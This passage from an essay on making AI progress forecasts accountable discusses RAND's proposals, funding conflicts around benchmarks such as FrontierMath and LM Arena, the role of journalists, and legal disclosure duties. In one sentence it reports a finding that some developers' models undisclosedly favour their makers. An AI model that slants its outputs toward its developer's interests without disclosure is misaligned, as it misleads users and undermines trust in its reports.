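METR's reviews cover one company's claims at a time. In RAND's 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues propose checks on forecasting as a whole, starting with the mathematical models behind influential forecasts. Independent teams would try to reproduce the models' results, look for coding errors, change the assumptions and compare the predictions with events. The critic titotal did some of this work for *AI 2027*, unpaid, and Sarma and colleagues want institutions that do it routinely.

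Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They would spread the work across universities, government, civil society and international partnerships, so that it doesn't depend on a single funder or administration.

The most ambitious proposal is for developers to adopt a standard measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and share the results with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium. The consortium could publish an industry average without revealing any one company's figures. Companies currently measure different things, so nobody can combine their figures.

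A common measure of automation would also make planning easier. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance what would make them abandon the assumption that AGI is far away, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Governments cannot apply that test while each company defines automation for itself.

The first developer to share such figures could help competitors or attract regulators, so each company would prefer the others to start. Sarma and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments or an agreement organized by the government. Airlines have faced a similar problem because they compete with each other, but they send flight data to a US safety program run by MITRE, a nonprofit, which looks for hazards across the industry. However, airlines share an interest in preventing crashes, while developers who report slow progress might lose investors.

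RAND's report has an unusual conflict of interest. Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. Betley and colleagues found that some of these companies' models favor their makers without disclosing it. The report's proposals would place more demands on developers, so they show no obvious favoritism, but a forecasting institution that relied on such drafts would need to check for it.

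### Who pays the independents

Auditors can be formally independent and still report what their clients want. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and the factories responded by polluting less.

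The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. AI developers could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund and having someone else assign evaluators to companies.

#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that several forecasting surveys use, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems weren't told this, and that the public learned of it only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

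OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated better terms. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The public version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model and used less computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems.

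Who funds a benchmark matters even if nobody cheats. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, unlike its competitors, could see what kinds of problems its models would face. Forecasters who extrapolated from o3's score didn't know about the funding until the day the score was announced. Disclosing it earlier would have been easy and would have given people information they couldn't have guessed.

A forecast that depends on a benchmark should specify that someone other than the model's developer runs the test and that only a publicly available model counts. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the answers they prefer, and that version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

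#### Philanthropists and subscribers

Most independent forecasters rely on donations. The Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI and RAND's AI researchers have all received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic.

It isn't clear which way a funder's interests would bias a forecast. An Anthropic investor might like early AGI dates, and so might a donor who worries about AI risk and wants others to worry too. But LEAP's experts expected AGI decades later than Anthropic did, which suits neither motive. A more practical concern is that these organizations share a funder, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Universities and governments could pay for some forecasting panels to reduce dependence on that funder.

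Selling forecasts avoids reliance on donors but creates other incentives. Frontier Watch, a commercial product from the company Q16, combines expert judgments and public evidence into a number between 0 and 1 for how close AI is to superintelligence. The basic reading is free, and customers pay for the analysis behind it. Q16 doesn't develop advanced models. It discloses its financial interest and argues that it profits from being accurate.

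That argument would be more convincing if customers could check the readings' accuracy. Q16 hasn't precisely defined superintelligence, so nobody can say whether a reading of 0.4 was right. A rising number probably also sells more subscriptions than a steady one. Frontier Watch could fix part of this by adding dated forecasts that resolve within a year.

### What journalists can do

Reporters could improve forecasts without waiting for companies to change. When Amodei made his prediction about code in March 2025, a careful news story might have read:

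*Dario Amodei, whose company announced a $3.5 billion fundraising round last week, said AI could be writing 90% of code within six months. He did not say whose code he meant, how likely this was or how he had worked it out.*

The reporter would have needed to ask Amodei those questions before writing the second sentence, and he might have answered them. An editor could then have put September 10 in the calendar and assigned someone to find out what happened. Most of the confusion over "absolutely true" arose because journalists relied on Amodei's own account of whether his forecast had come true.

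There is some evidence that people speak more carefully when they expect their claims to be checked. Before the 2012 US election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to a random group of state legislators to remind them that fact-checkers in their state could damage their reputations. These legislators were less likely than others to have their accuracy publicly questioned over the following months. However, such challenges were rare in every group, so the effect was small in absolute terms, and the legislators who were sent letters may have said less rather than spoken more carefully.

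Journalists also need to report the uncertainty in independent findings. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) includes a one-sentence summary stating that Anthropic is developing its AI "twice as quickly as last year". The summary omits that METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and was very uncertain.

News organizations also have interests to disclose. OpenAI has paid for Axios to expand its local newsrooms and licenses articles from several other publishers, while The New York Times has sued it. Reporters may also fear that an executive will give the next interview to a friendlier outlet. That risk would be lower if many outlets asked every executive the same questions, because a refusal to answer would then draw more attention than the questions themselves.

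### A legal duty to publish methods

Governments could require companies to disclose information they won't share voluntarily. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make AI developers more open about many of the subjects their index covers. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the index than those that didn't, but that may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

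Lawmakers could copy existing disclosure rules. Since 1977, anyone who publishes an election poll in France has had to state who conducted it, who bought it, how many people took part and when. The polling company also files its methods with a public commission. EU rules on share sales go further, requiring a company that puts a profit forecast in its prospectus to explain its main assumptions and separate those its managers can influence from those they can't. An AI developer following that rule would separate "we will spend $100 billion on computing" from "models will keep improving as computing power grows".

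In the United States, companies could challenge such a law as compelled speech. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might similarly argue that its reasons for expecting AGI are opinions that the government can't force it to explain.

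Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring disclosure when companies ask for public help. Witnesses before House committees already have to disclose certain government grants and payments from foreign governments. Committees could also ask a company that bases its testimony on a forecast to supply a probability, its main assumptions and a list of its earlier forecasts. Agencies could ask for the same when a company seeks public money or new rules. A company that didn't want to explain its forecast could leave it out of its testimony or request.

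A duty that covered only numbers could make forecasts vaguer, because executives would say "soon" instead of "by 2028". The duty would work better if it covered any claim about timing that a company uses to support a request.

Developers will try to influence the details of disclosure rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden large parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Lawmakers will need developers' help to decide which methods a company can safely publish. Because developers have a stake in the answer, lawmakers should also hear from METR, RAND and academic forecasters.
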